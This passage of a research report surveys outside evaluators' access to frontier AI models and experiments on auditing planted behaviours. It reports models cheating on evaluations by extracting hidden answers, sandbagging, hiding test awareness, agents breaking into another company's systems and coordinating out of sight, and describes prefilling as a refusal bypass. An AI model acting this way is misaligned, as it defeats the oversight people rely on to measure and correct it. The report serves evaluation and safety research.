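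These incidents did not depend on where the model's weights were held. None of them put Anthropic's weights at risk, but third parties still had to deal with the consequences. Vetting the tester would not have helped much, because AISI is a government institute with its own security team and is about as trustworthy a tester as a developer could find. A developer that grants safeguards-off access therefore has to examine the tester's sandbox and monitoring as well as its staff.

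This could shut out small research groups, which seldom have security staff to watch a network. AISI or a developer could lend them a hardened environment, although a developer that hosts the tests can see everything an evaluator tries. Many groups would not need one, because a researcher who studies a model's answers in conversation, without connecting it to a program that runs its commands, adds almost nothing to this risk.

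## METR, Apollo and other independent safety researchers

Unlike AISI, private evaluators have no government backing, so they see unreleased models only when a developer agrees. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an American non-profit that measures how much AI agents can do without human help. It relies on donations and takes no payment for its assessments. However, METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* notes that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens. The paper lists 15 model evaluations from March 2023 to September 2026, 12 of which METR did in partnership with developers. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen laboratory whose weights anyone can download.

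### Testing before release

OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025. METR complained that it had less time to test them than earlier models such as o1, as TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported, and warned that its results might be incomplete. METR apparently did have access to the right versions, since OpenAI wrote in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that outside assessors had received early checkpoints of o3 and the final launch candidates.

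METR received more information when it tested GPT-5 that summer, including the model's reasoning text and OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist". METR had an AI system review the reasoning text, which caught many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the checklist answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. Evaluators need such background because they cannot watch the training. For example, if a developer had trained a model to keep suspicious thoughts out of its reasoning, clean reasoning text would prove very little.

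The public report on GPT-5 left some of this out. Sato, a METR employee, said the redactions were details of the checklist, some longer extracts of reasoning, and context about an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI. Sato added that none of them affected the conclusions.

In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards. It also provided the raw reasoning text, a setup guide for its coding agent, and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR (2026) then tried to estimate the model's time horizon at a 50% success rate rather than AISI's 80%. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted such attempts.

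| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

An evaluator who missed the cheating would have reported a figure more than twenty times METR's standard one. METR did not trust any of the three figures. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

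METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. The two sides had an informal understanding that this review would look only for confidential material, and METR changed no conclusions because of it. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. It had already said in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had never meant to claim to be auditing anyone. Since METR's verdict on GPT-5.6 was mostly reassuring, the episode gives little evidence of how OpenAI would treat a damaging one.

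### Reasoning that models no longer write down

METR found the misbehaviour it saw somewhat reassuring. OpenAI had detected and reported incidents in which the model cheated or hid what it had done, so METR thought OpenAI would probably also notice something worse. METR warned that much less misbehaviour in future models would be a reason for concern, because they might simply have learned to avoid detection.

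A finding by Apollo Research, which also had early access, makes that warning more pressing. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was far less likely than GPT-5.5 to write that it knew it was being tested. The newer model either recognized fewer tests or recognized them without writing that it had. METR saw the model reason a good deal about its test environment, which makes the first explanation hard to believe.

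Raw reasoning text is the best evidence an outsider has on such questions, but that may change. AISI's December 2026 report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows. Evaluators who negotiated for years to see the reasoning text may soon need access to activations or training records to learn the same things.

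### Models used only inside companies

Tests before release do not cover the months in which a company's own staff have already been using the model. METR's first Frontier Risk Report examined this period. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, along with information that included how they used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes the main result, which was that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge. METR could hardly have reached this conclusion without access to the models. It has since done a second round of assessments, from August to October 2026, and has published an independent assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October.

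METR has also checked Anthropic's arguments about risk. In October 2025, Anthropic showed METR redacted and unredacted drafts of a report arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage (METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025)). A reviewer with both drafts can tell whether the redacted passages would change a reader's mind. Anthropic again shared an unredacted report for Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) reviewed it in March.

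In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated research. It published its original review and an updated one, explained how they differed, and expected Anthropic to revise its public report to match. This kind of independence is useful because readers can see what changed after Anthropic responded. But a reviewer of documents still has to assume that the developer's answers are honest, and a developer that wanted to mislead METR would know which records METR had not seen.

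### Why a fixed delay may cost more over time

All of this access lets outsiders study models, but not necessarily use them for their own research. The LessWrong post *Model access for third-parties*, written in late June 2026, is about this second use. It argues that equal access might help outside safety groups more than having ten times as many staff, and that these groups should make getting it a top priority for the next 6 to 12 months.

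The post lists five causes of an access gap. The author expected the first to be the most severe: a company may never release its best model, or may sell it only to partners such as the military. A company may also release a model months after its own staff start using it, and the author expected such delays to grow as governments became involved. Safeguards may block outsiders but not insiders. Prices and rate limits may keep outsiders from using a model as heavily, although the author thought philanthropists could cover the cost if companies charged no markup. Finally, outsiders may not be able to fine-tune the model for their own tasks.

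The argument about delay is mathematical. Let U(*T*) be the factor by which the best internal model at time *T* speeds up research, and let *δ* be the delay before outsiders get it. Insiders then work faster than outsiders by a factor of

U(*T*) / U(*T* − *δ*)

If U doubles every six months, a three-month delay always lowers it by a factor of about 1.4. That factor grows only if progress is faster than exponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. The post assumes this and takes its figures from the AI Futures model, a forecast of AI progress. In those figures, U rises 2.7-fold between August and November 2028, 9-fold in the next three months and 20-fold in the three after that.

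The table shows the post's row for February 2029. The calculation added below it assumes that a fifth of an outside researcher's work, such as meetings or waiting for a developer to reply, takes as long as before.

| | Best internal model | Model three months older | Model six months older |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post's figures for software research | 84× | 9× | 3.3× |
| With a fifth of the work not sped up | 4.8× | 3.5× | 2.3× |

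The post estimates that outsiders work nine times slower than insiders if their access is delayed by three months. With the bottleneck, they work 1.4 times slower after a three-month delay and about half as fast after a six-month delay. The post acknowledges that its table probably overstates the gap, because outsiders often do work that AI speeds up less than software research. The largest figures therefore shouldn't be taken literally, but being half as productive as the staff of the company they are trying to check would still be a serious handicap for outsiders.

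The length of the delay is also uncertain. The author guessed that public models would lag 3 to 6 months behind the best internal ones. The nine-week wait for Fable 5 understates the delay, because Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview before the company announced it. The author also gave about a 10% chance that the Mythos generation would be the last that anyone could buy. Companies have since kept selling new models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2, so the most severe cause on the list has not yet occurred.

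### Filters that stopped safety work

The author expected safeguards to matter little and had not seen outside safety researchers complain about them, but several did in the replies. A researcher at Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI control, wrote that cyber safeguards had been "a huge issue for our control work", even on Claude Opus 4.8. Control research tests whether monitoring and other limits can stop a model that is trying to do harm. Researchers therefore have to get a model to write attacks, which the filters are designed to detect.

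Fable also had filters for research on AI itself. Apollo said in the same discussion that it did not have access to Fable without them. A METR employee wrote that always working under Fable's safeguards would badly hurt METR's ability to measure how well models do AI research. Skill at AI research is the model ability that matters most for the access gap. Commenters knew of programmes that relax cyber filters for approved users, but of none that do the same for AI research. The European Union's code of practice, however, expects evaluators to get models with minimal safeguards.

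Ordinary users reported mixed experiences. A strategy researcher at Forethought, a research group, was blocked fairly often during about five days with Fable, while only reviewing documents and thinking through arguments. Another user used about 2 million tokens on interpretability work with small models and was never blocked. Some of the refusals may have come from the biology filter, since one concerned a comparison with the human brain. One researcher stopped using Fable for this kind of work because they feared it might quietly give worse answers when it did not refuse. Open refusals do less damage to research than suspected sabotage, because users are at least told when a filter sends them to a weaker model.

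### Whether evaluators may say what they have

Another participant asked whether METR was forbidden to discuss its level of access. The METR employee said they could probably share some things but did not remember the exact policy. METR normally describes its access in its report on each model, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol. The employee guessed that if a developer refused to give METR the access it needed to an unannounced model, METR would complain to the company and wait until release to tell the public, but would go to the government before then if it could not rule out an imminent catastrophe.

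METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains some of this caution. METR refers to each unreleased model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and warns its staff that even confirming a *lack* of access can reveal information. If METR issued denials for all models but one, its silence about that one would suggest that it had access. New employees practise with mock questioning, and METR keeps a log of slips and near-misses.

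METR's security measures are stricter than those of many companies that test models. Staff log in with phishing-resistant credentials from approved devices, and only people working on an evaluation can query the model or read its outputs. METR's internal systems also check that every request is authorized. In April, hobbyists reached Mythos Preview through a contractor system that apparently lacked such a check. METR's arrangement therefore gives attackers few additional accounts to target, and those accounts are hard to steal.

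People in the discussion gave two reasons for evaluators to keep quiet about special access: publicity attracts hackers who want the keys, and a developer that helps one group will hear from others demanding the same. Critics replied that a developer can refuse a request with almost no trouble, and that safety groups should not make the companies' arguments for them. The critics are right about publicly released models. If METR has to use Fable with its filters on, readers need to know that to judge METR's results, and disclosing it would give hackers nothing to steal. Secrecy is easier to defend for an unreleased model or for access to unfiltered hacking ability.

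### The companies' reasons

Developers have reasons to hesitate. Fine-tuning access could reveal details of how they build their models and let a user train away the safeguards. An evaluator that works with several rivals, as METR does, might leak one developer's trade secrets to another, even by accident. Commercial motives may also play a part. One commenter found that Fable blocked questions about pretraining even for toy models and suspected that Anthropic was protecting itself from competition more than from danger.

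Senior staff at AI companies told the post's author that outside groups could best improve their chances of access by improving their security. The author doubted this because Anthropic had picked its Glasswing partners for the importance of their software, so a safety group with perfect security would still not have qualified. METR and AISI also already had good security, yet as far as the author knew, they could not use the best internal models to speed up their own work. METR does use tokens from developers for research and engineering as well as evaluations, but it does not say which models the tokens are for.

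One reply was more optimistic about the security risks of outside access. As companies hire more people and worry more about spies, they will want internal systems that remain safe even if an employee is hostile. Those systems would also make it safer to give outsiders access. If a company gave access to one outsider for every five employees, and the outsiders protected their accounts equally well, the expected number of compromised accounts would rise by a fifth. The reply also noted that most safety researchers will be outside the leading company when the work matters most, because only one company can lead, and that company may restrict its best model to a small group of its own staff. Researchers at developers therefore have their own reason to want good access for outsiders.

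### OpenAI's investigation and the three dismissals

OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood to study its agents' behaviour after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. METR published its findings in late August. On 9 September, US Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to ask whether OpenAI had limited the inquiry. Citing *The New York Times*, Blumenthal (2026) wrote that OpenAI had dictated the terms and supplied data covering only one week. Other researchers later found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, where agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's had communicated for weeks.

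Blumenthal is promoting a bill to make outside audits mandatory, so he had an interest in showing that voluntary ones fall short. Still, investigators who see one week of data cannot tell how long an operation lasted. He asked OpenAI, among other things, whether METR had requested more data and been refused.

About three weeks later, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact for the investigation, Mikita Balesni had also worked on it, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) gives the fullest account of both sides.

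OpenAI says an investigation found a pattern of misconduct, including clear violations of its rules for handling sensitive information, but it has not published the details. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the company denied the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. OpenAI told Forlini nothing that linked the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face.

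Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, verbally but not in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he replied. Wang said she was told she was fired for accessing an executive's email. She said that OpenAI had given her this access for recruiting, and that she had asked for its removal when she no longer needed it. Balesni believed that the company had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter of 8 October, the three also denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of GPT-6 Astra to the press.

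These accounts may be compatible, since Korbak could have broken a rule about what to send METR while doing the job OpenAI had given him. Outsiders can't judge whether he did, because neither the rule nor what he sent is public. The reason Wang reported had nothing to do with METR, so the dismissals were not simply punishment for talking to evaluators.

Outside investigators rely on people inside a company to tell them which records exist and what they mean. Whoever is right, an employee who watched METR's main contact leave with a security guard, without a public explanation, may answer their questions more cautiously. The three employees feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give auditors much less access.

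### Evaluators inside OpenAI

OpenAI continued that work. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo, the interpretability company Goodfire and the research group Transluce to carry out assessments from within the company. Depending on the assessment, the groups can see model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the researchers responsible (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

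Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, whereas outside evaluators had about a week with some Claude models in 2025. They will examine whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether strong tests bring out such behaviour, whether it has occurred in internal use, and whether monitoring would catch the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model learns from rewards. OpenAI chose the run, but METR sets its own priorities within it.

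Apollo's publication terms are better than METR's were in June. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its case. It may not publish what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. This rule keeps rumours out of the reports, but an employee's warning may never reach the public if OpenAI will not confirm it and no record supports it.

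Goodfire's role is less independent, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned OpenAI down, which suggests that Goodfire values its independence.

These agreements also fall short of what Altman promised. On 12 September, after Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with the same access as its employees, he said OpenAI would do the same. Under the agreements, assessors get only the access that the agreed scope of each assessment requires. Mowshowitz praised the choice of groups but thought OpenAI appeared to be retreating from the pledge. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. Apollo can publish a list of the questions it could not assess, but it cannot make OpenAI open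 the records needed to answer them.

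## Experiments that compare audits with and without access to model internals

OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 let a few evaluators see training data and model checkpoints, but most outside researchers can only send prompts and read answers. To measure how much this limited access hinders them, experimenters plant a hidden behaviour in a model and ask auditors with different kinds of access to find it. The experimenters know what they planted, so they can score every method.

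In an early experiment, Marks and colleagues varied what auditors could use to find a model's hidden objective (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). They trained the model to pursue reward hacking, which means earning high scores in ways its developers did not intend, and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found it. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that sparse autoencoders, tools that break activations into features a person can label, could recover the objective. Asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions.

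This suggests that access to internals helps, but four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from skill or luck. If one team can read activations and search the training data while another can do neither, comparing their results also does not show which kind of access mattered. And because the model had a hidden objective, the game could not measure how often the teams would have reported one in a model that had none.

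### AISI's game with models that hide their ability

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a later AISI game that included normal models as well as ones that sandbagged, meaning they deliberately underperformed on tests. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which sandbagged unless the prompt contained a hidden "password". A blue team of the same size had to identify those two.

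For the first 160 person-hours, the blue team could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations, but not train the models. For the next 80, it could also fine-tune them. The table shows how likely the blue team thought each model was to be sandbagging.

| Model | What it really was | Without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on most tests | 25% | 96% |
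| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Innocent, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Innocent, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Innocent, a small model padded to look bigger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Someone tossing a coin for each model would get at least two right 81% of the time, so the totals are weak evidence about the value of access. The results for individual models are more informative.

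Cedar was a Llama model with 70 billion parameters that the red team had trained to imitate one with 8 billion. It made the same mistakes a weaker model would make, so its transcripts contained nothing suspicious. After the first phase, the blue team was confident that Cedar was the only one of the five models that should be deployed.

However, the team had also trained probes, small classifiers that look for a pattern in activations, to detect deception, and these gave clearly elevated scores for Cedar across many tests. The probes also reacted to harmless habits, such as Baobab's double negatives, and the team did not trust them enough to change its verdict. Access to internals had produced the right answer about Cedar, but the auditors had no good way to distinguish it from a false alarm.

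The team settled the matter by fine-tuning Cedar on a single correct answer, written by a Claude model, to a question from the test. Cedar's scores rose sharply. The team ran out of time to try the same method on Oak, but later analysis found that it would have raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by 35 percentage points. Training on other tasks did not raise Oak's score, because Oak sandbagged so selectively that only an example of the right task worked.

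The method also raised the scores of some models that were not hiding any ability, including Baobab's by 10 points on a hard science test. It is therefore better at recovering a model's full ability than at proving that the model was hiding it. That is enough for many safety tests, such as whether a model could help with a cyberattack, because the evaluator needs to know what the model can do, whatever the reason for its earlier low score.

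Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that develop sandbagging on their own. A model that detects it is being trained could also perform well on the training examples and still underperform elsewhere.

#### Changing activations instead of weights

Changing a model's activations directly can elicit sandbagged capabilities as well as fine-tuning does. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes a method that finds the direction in which a model's activations differ between honest and sandbagged answers, then sets the activations' position along that direction to its value in honest answers. Across eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between sandbagged and honest performance. Earlier attempts, which added a fixed amount to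 the activations, often failed because full performance returns only when the position is close to the honest value.

*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) points out that such methods have a practical drawback because they require access to the weights, and someone with that access can already fine-tune the model. For outsiders, fine-tuning has a further advantage because a developer can offer it through an API without revealing any activations. AISI's method needed only one worked example per test. A developer could run that training itself, return the new score, and delete the altered model.

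Fine-tuning may also help find hidden behaviours other than sandbagging. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that, in controlled settings, a restricted form of fine-tuning brought out such behaviours without the auditor knowing what triggers them. Nobody has yet compared this method with other auditing methods.

### Secrets that models would not tell

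Query access did much better in an experiment on concealed knowledge. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) trained three families of models to use a secret but deny knowing it. One family gave hints about a secret word, another obeyed instructions written in code, and the third tailored its advice to the user's gender. A smaller model then audited them by trying to guess each secret.

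The most effective methods used only text. In prefilling, the auditor writes the start of the model's reply, for example "My secret is:", and the model continues it. In user persona sampling, the model writes the user's next message, where its training to keep the secret may not apply. These methods succeeded more than 90% of the time with the coded instructions and the user's gender. They worked less well on the secret word, but asking for the word in another language improved the results.

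Tools that read activations also helped the auditor, though less, partly because a model can refuse a question without recalling the secret. Its activations may then contain no trace of the secret, so an auditor using these tools still has to find a prompt that makes the model recall it.

In an earlier draft of the study, these tools did much better on the secret-word models. The researchers had trained those models on a narrow set of examples, which left traces of the secret throughout their activations. The tools lost much of this advantage once the researchers mixed ordinary conversations into the training.

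Prefilling and user persona sampling count as query access, but an ordinary chat service may not allow them. A developer could enable them for approved evaluators without revealing anything about the model's internals. Attackers use prefilling to get around refusals, which is a reason not to offer it to everyone.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues compared the two approaches on a larger scale. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or inventing citations, in Llama 3.3 70B, training each in four ways to make 56 models. Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. An investigation counted as a success if any of its ten final guesses was right.

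| What the investigator could use besides ordinary chat | Kind of access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Query | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user persona sampling or raw text completion | Query | 34.5–35.0% |
| Raw text completion, with a helper model writing many prompts | Query | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling, with the helper | Query | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with the helper | Query | 51.6% |
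| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | Query | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Internal | 22.3% |

Steering changes a model's activations as it runs to push its answers in some direction. Here it hurt the audits because the steered model's answers often described faults it did not have, and the investigator followed those false leads. The other tools that used model internals were more useful, but none did as well overall as the best query-based ones.

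How much the internal tools helped depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the model. The five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. They lowered the rate by about 4 points on models with the stronger kind. The hardest models to audit had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training, and no tool, internal or otherwise, beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points on them.

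These results partly measure how good Haiku is as an investigator. In two thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion, Haiku never used it. On a model that cheated at programming tasks by hardcoding the expected test results, a sparse autoencoder picked out features about competitive programming, but Haiku kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. A better investigator might learn more from the same internals, so AuditBench is weak evidence about what access to internals could eventually reveal.

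AuditBench also contained no innocent models, so it could not measure false accusations, the blue team's main problem in AISI's game. It had no fine-tuning tools either, so it did not test the method that worked best in that game.

### When the right prompt is rare

Many of AuditBench's behaviours show up in ordinary conversation, but Lamerton and Roger planted a much narrower one. Their models encouraged users to commit extreme acts, such as political violence, in favour of one politician, but only when a user already held extreme views that would help that politician. The models did this about 70% of the time under those conditions and otherwise behaved like normal assistants.

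Auditors using five query-based techniques detected nothing in any of the models, even when they knew what kind of user triggered the behaviour. When they instead knew which politician was involved, the best technique succeeded 17% of the time on one model.

A simple calculation shows why rare triggers are hard to find. If a fraction *ε* of an auditor's prompts would trigger the behaviour, the chance of missing it in *m* independent prompts is

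(1 − *ε*)^*m*

If one prompt in 10,000 triggers a behaviour, an auditor who sends 1,000 prompts has less than a 10% chance of seeing it. Reaching 95% takes about 30,000 prompts. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves a more general result, which also covers auditors who choose each prompt based on earlier answers. If the trigger is rare in testing but common in use, an auditor limited to queries can't reliably estimate the risk without sending many more than 1/*ε* queries, where *ε* is the trigger's frequency in testing.

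Lamerton and Roger found the behaviour more easily in the training data than by querying the model. They drew 100 random conversations from the data and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning each one was. This method picked out harmful examples even when they made up about 3% of the data, although its precision fell as they became rarer. At 3%, a sample of 100 would contain three harmful examples on average and none about 4% of the time. The developer could run this check on its own servers and show the auditor only the flagged conversations, so the auditor would not need access to activations or weights.

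### Planted behaviours and natural ones

Models with planted behaviours may be poor stand-ins for real ones. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied odd behaviours that nobody had planted. For example, Google's Gemma 3 misread a short function that returns a random number. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error fell from 26 of 30 answers to 1 of 30.

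They collected many such experiments and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a given change to the prompt would change the behaviour. In some runs it could also use one of three tools that describe a model's activations. All three kinds of tool had helped in earlier auditing games, but none improved its predictions here. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also did no better with the tools than without them. The tools usually identified both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the causal link between them.

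This result weakens the case for giving evaluators activations to read. Karvonen and colleagues had established the causes through query access alone, by editing prompts and sampling new answers, at a cost of $1 to $2 per investigation. Internals might still help explain natural behaviour, because the study tested only read-only access. It left out steering and other interventions because a predictor that could intervene might simply run the experiment instead of predicting its result.

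Planted behaviours can also make internal tools look worse than they are. *Pando* (2026) tested 720 models that followed a hidden rule, for example about when to buy a car. When a model explained its rule truthfully, asking it worked at least as well as every internal method. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 80 of these models and found that the original training had damaged their general conversation and reasoning. They retrained the models more gently and tested the logit lens, an internal tool that converts a model's intermediate computations into likely next words. Its ability to identify the rule improved most in the models whose general abilities recovered most.

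Wang and colleagues then planted biases about patients' race, gender or age in medical models and had an AI auditor investigate 163 of them. All three internal tools helped the auditor find the racial bias, but steering made it slightly worse at finding the age bias. Audits that only queried the model worked best when the model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning, so they may find less as newer models need less written reasoning.

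### The argument that queries are insufficient

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) set out the main case for deeper access before any of these experiments. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, so queries can reveal failures but cannot rule them out. A developer who knows the test can train the model to pass it without fixing the underlying flaw. An auditor who sees only the final answer cannot study the model separately from its filters. The reasons a model gives for its decisions are often not the real ones.

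Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model flatters users by agreeing with their politics. Querying the model can only produce examples where it did or did not do this. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the model does not tailor its answers to users' politics. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to be able to fine-tune models, use gradients to search for failures, and see documentation, training data and the developer's own test results.

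The later experiments support some parts of this argument better than others. Fine-tuning exposed hidden ability that transcripts and prompting had missed. Casper and colleagues treat fine-tuning as part of white-box access, but Charnock and colleagues place it at their middle level, below full access to activations and gradients. The loyalty experiment supports giving auditors access to training data, which is separate from access to internals. Both results suggest that ordinary query access is insufficient for a rigorous audit, but neither shows that an auditor needs full internal access.

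The evidence for reading activations is mixed. Probes were right about Cedar but hard to trust, and in AuditBench well-organized prompting beat every internal tool. None of these experiments tested gradient-based search in an audit, so they don't settle whether it helps auditors. Casper and colleagues acknowledged that some query-based attacks compete well with gradient-based search on language models.

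*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least query access. Queries show how the system behaves, work on any kind of model, and carry fewer risks than deeper access. This is compatible with the argument of Casper and colleagues, since the minimum may not be enough. In AISI's game, even the evidence from fine-tuning was a change in the model's answers.

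A developer that wants more useful audits with little extra exposure could therefore start by allowing prefilling, raw text completion, fine-tuning on its own servers, and checks of the training data. Full access to activations and gradients has a weaker record so far. However, nearly all this evidence comes from small or medium-sized models and early versions of the tools.

### What each kind of research needs

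The table shows the minimum access a researcher needs to do each task on a particular model. It draws mainly on work by Bucknall and Trager and by Casper and colleagues.

| Task | Least access | Can an open-weight model stand in? |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Query access, with safeguards off for dangerous abilities | No, because the result describes one model |
| Probability-based measurements | Partial: token probabilities | For developing the method |
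| Fine-tuning to bring out hidden ability | Partial: fine-tuning through an API | For developing the method |
| Probes on activations | Partial: selected activations, or a service that trains the probe | For developing the method, but each model needs its own probe |
| Steering | Full: changing activations | Often, for general questions |
| Gradient-based search for failures | Full: gradients | Partly, because some attacks carry over |
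| Circuit analysis, which traces how parts of a model produce an answer | Full: reading and changing activations | Often, if the open model has the same ability |
| Study of training checkpoints | Saved versions from during training, with at least query access to each | Only if the developer has published them |

A researcher may need less access than the table suggests. For example, someone can train a probe without seeing the activations if the developer's software does the training and returns only the scores. Researchers may also need more access to do good work. A capability test can be run with queries alone, but AISI's game shows that the test's result may be wrong if nobody has tried to fine-tune the model.

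### Open-weight models as substitutes

Most of the experiments above relied on open-weight models, which anyone can download and whose internals anyone can study. Such models have long supported much of the research that needs deep access. Bucknall and Trager examined 66 safety papers, 25 of which were about interpretability. None of those 25 relied on a commercial API alone. Fourteen used models that the researchers' own organization had built, nine used open models, and two combined several kinds of access.

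Open models can help outsiders find weaknesses in closed ones. Casper and colleagues note that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from a gradient-based search on open models. The researchers needed only query access to try the resulting prompts on the closed models. For this kind of work, access to a withheld model adds little until the final test.

An open model can't substitute for a closed one if it lacks the ability under study. Seven of the twelve researchers whom Bucknall and Trager interviewed in 2023 brought up abilities that appear only in larger models. One gave the example of telling a model to let *x* and *y* stand for certain words and then using the letters in conversation. GPT-4 did this easily, but the large open models of the time struggled, so it made little sense to look for the mechanism in them. The problem is smaller now that the best open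 models are only months behind closed ones, at least on AISI's cyber tasks. But open models still lack the newest abilities, which are the reason developers withhold models.

Findings may also fail to carry over to a withheld model that learned the same behaviour in a different way. The grafting study found that prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each produce sandbagging with a different direction in the activations. A detector built on password-locked open models could therefore miss sandbagging that a withheld model learned during reinforcement learning. In AuditBench, too, tools that worked on models trained one way often failed on models trained another way.

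Outsiders often do not know how a developer trained its model, which makes such a failure hard to foresee. Bucknall and Trager describe an author who attributed a model's behaviour to a training method based on human feedback, and learned after publication that the developer had not used that method on the model. An explanation taken from an open model can be wrong for the same reason.

A finding from open models is more likely to apply to a withheld model if it holds across several model sizes, families and training methods. Researchers still need at least a brief test on the withheld model. They can spend months developing and debugging their methods on open models, then ask the developer for a few days of deeper access to check the result. This keeps the period of added exposure short and suits questions about how models work in general, but not questions about one model's conduct. For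 example, no open model could have shown that Mythos 5 would attack real organizations during a test, or how often.

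## Remote work on model internals without handing over the weights

A researcher who needs a few days of deeper access to a withheld model can send the experiment to the machines that hold the weights and get back only the results, without needing a copy of the model. Academics already work this way on open models.

### One request to the National Deep Inference Fabric

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a free research service funded by the US National Science Foundation. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, Northeastern University developed it with a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, whose Delta machine runs the models. Researchers write their experiments with NNsight, an open-source Python library.

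In *NNsight and NDIF* (2024), Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues say they built the two systems because very large models are hard to study even when anyone may download them. Running a model with 530 billion parameters takes about 1 TB of memory on graphics processors (GPUs), far more than most university groups have. In the paper's survey of interpretability research, 60.6% of papers published since February 2023 used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test.

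One of their examples gives the model Llama 3.1 8B the prompt "The truth is the" and forces three of its neurons to a high value, which inverts the meaning of the answer (for example, "lie" instead of "truth"). The request goes through five steps:

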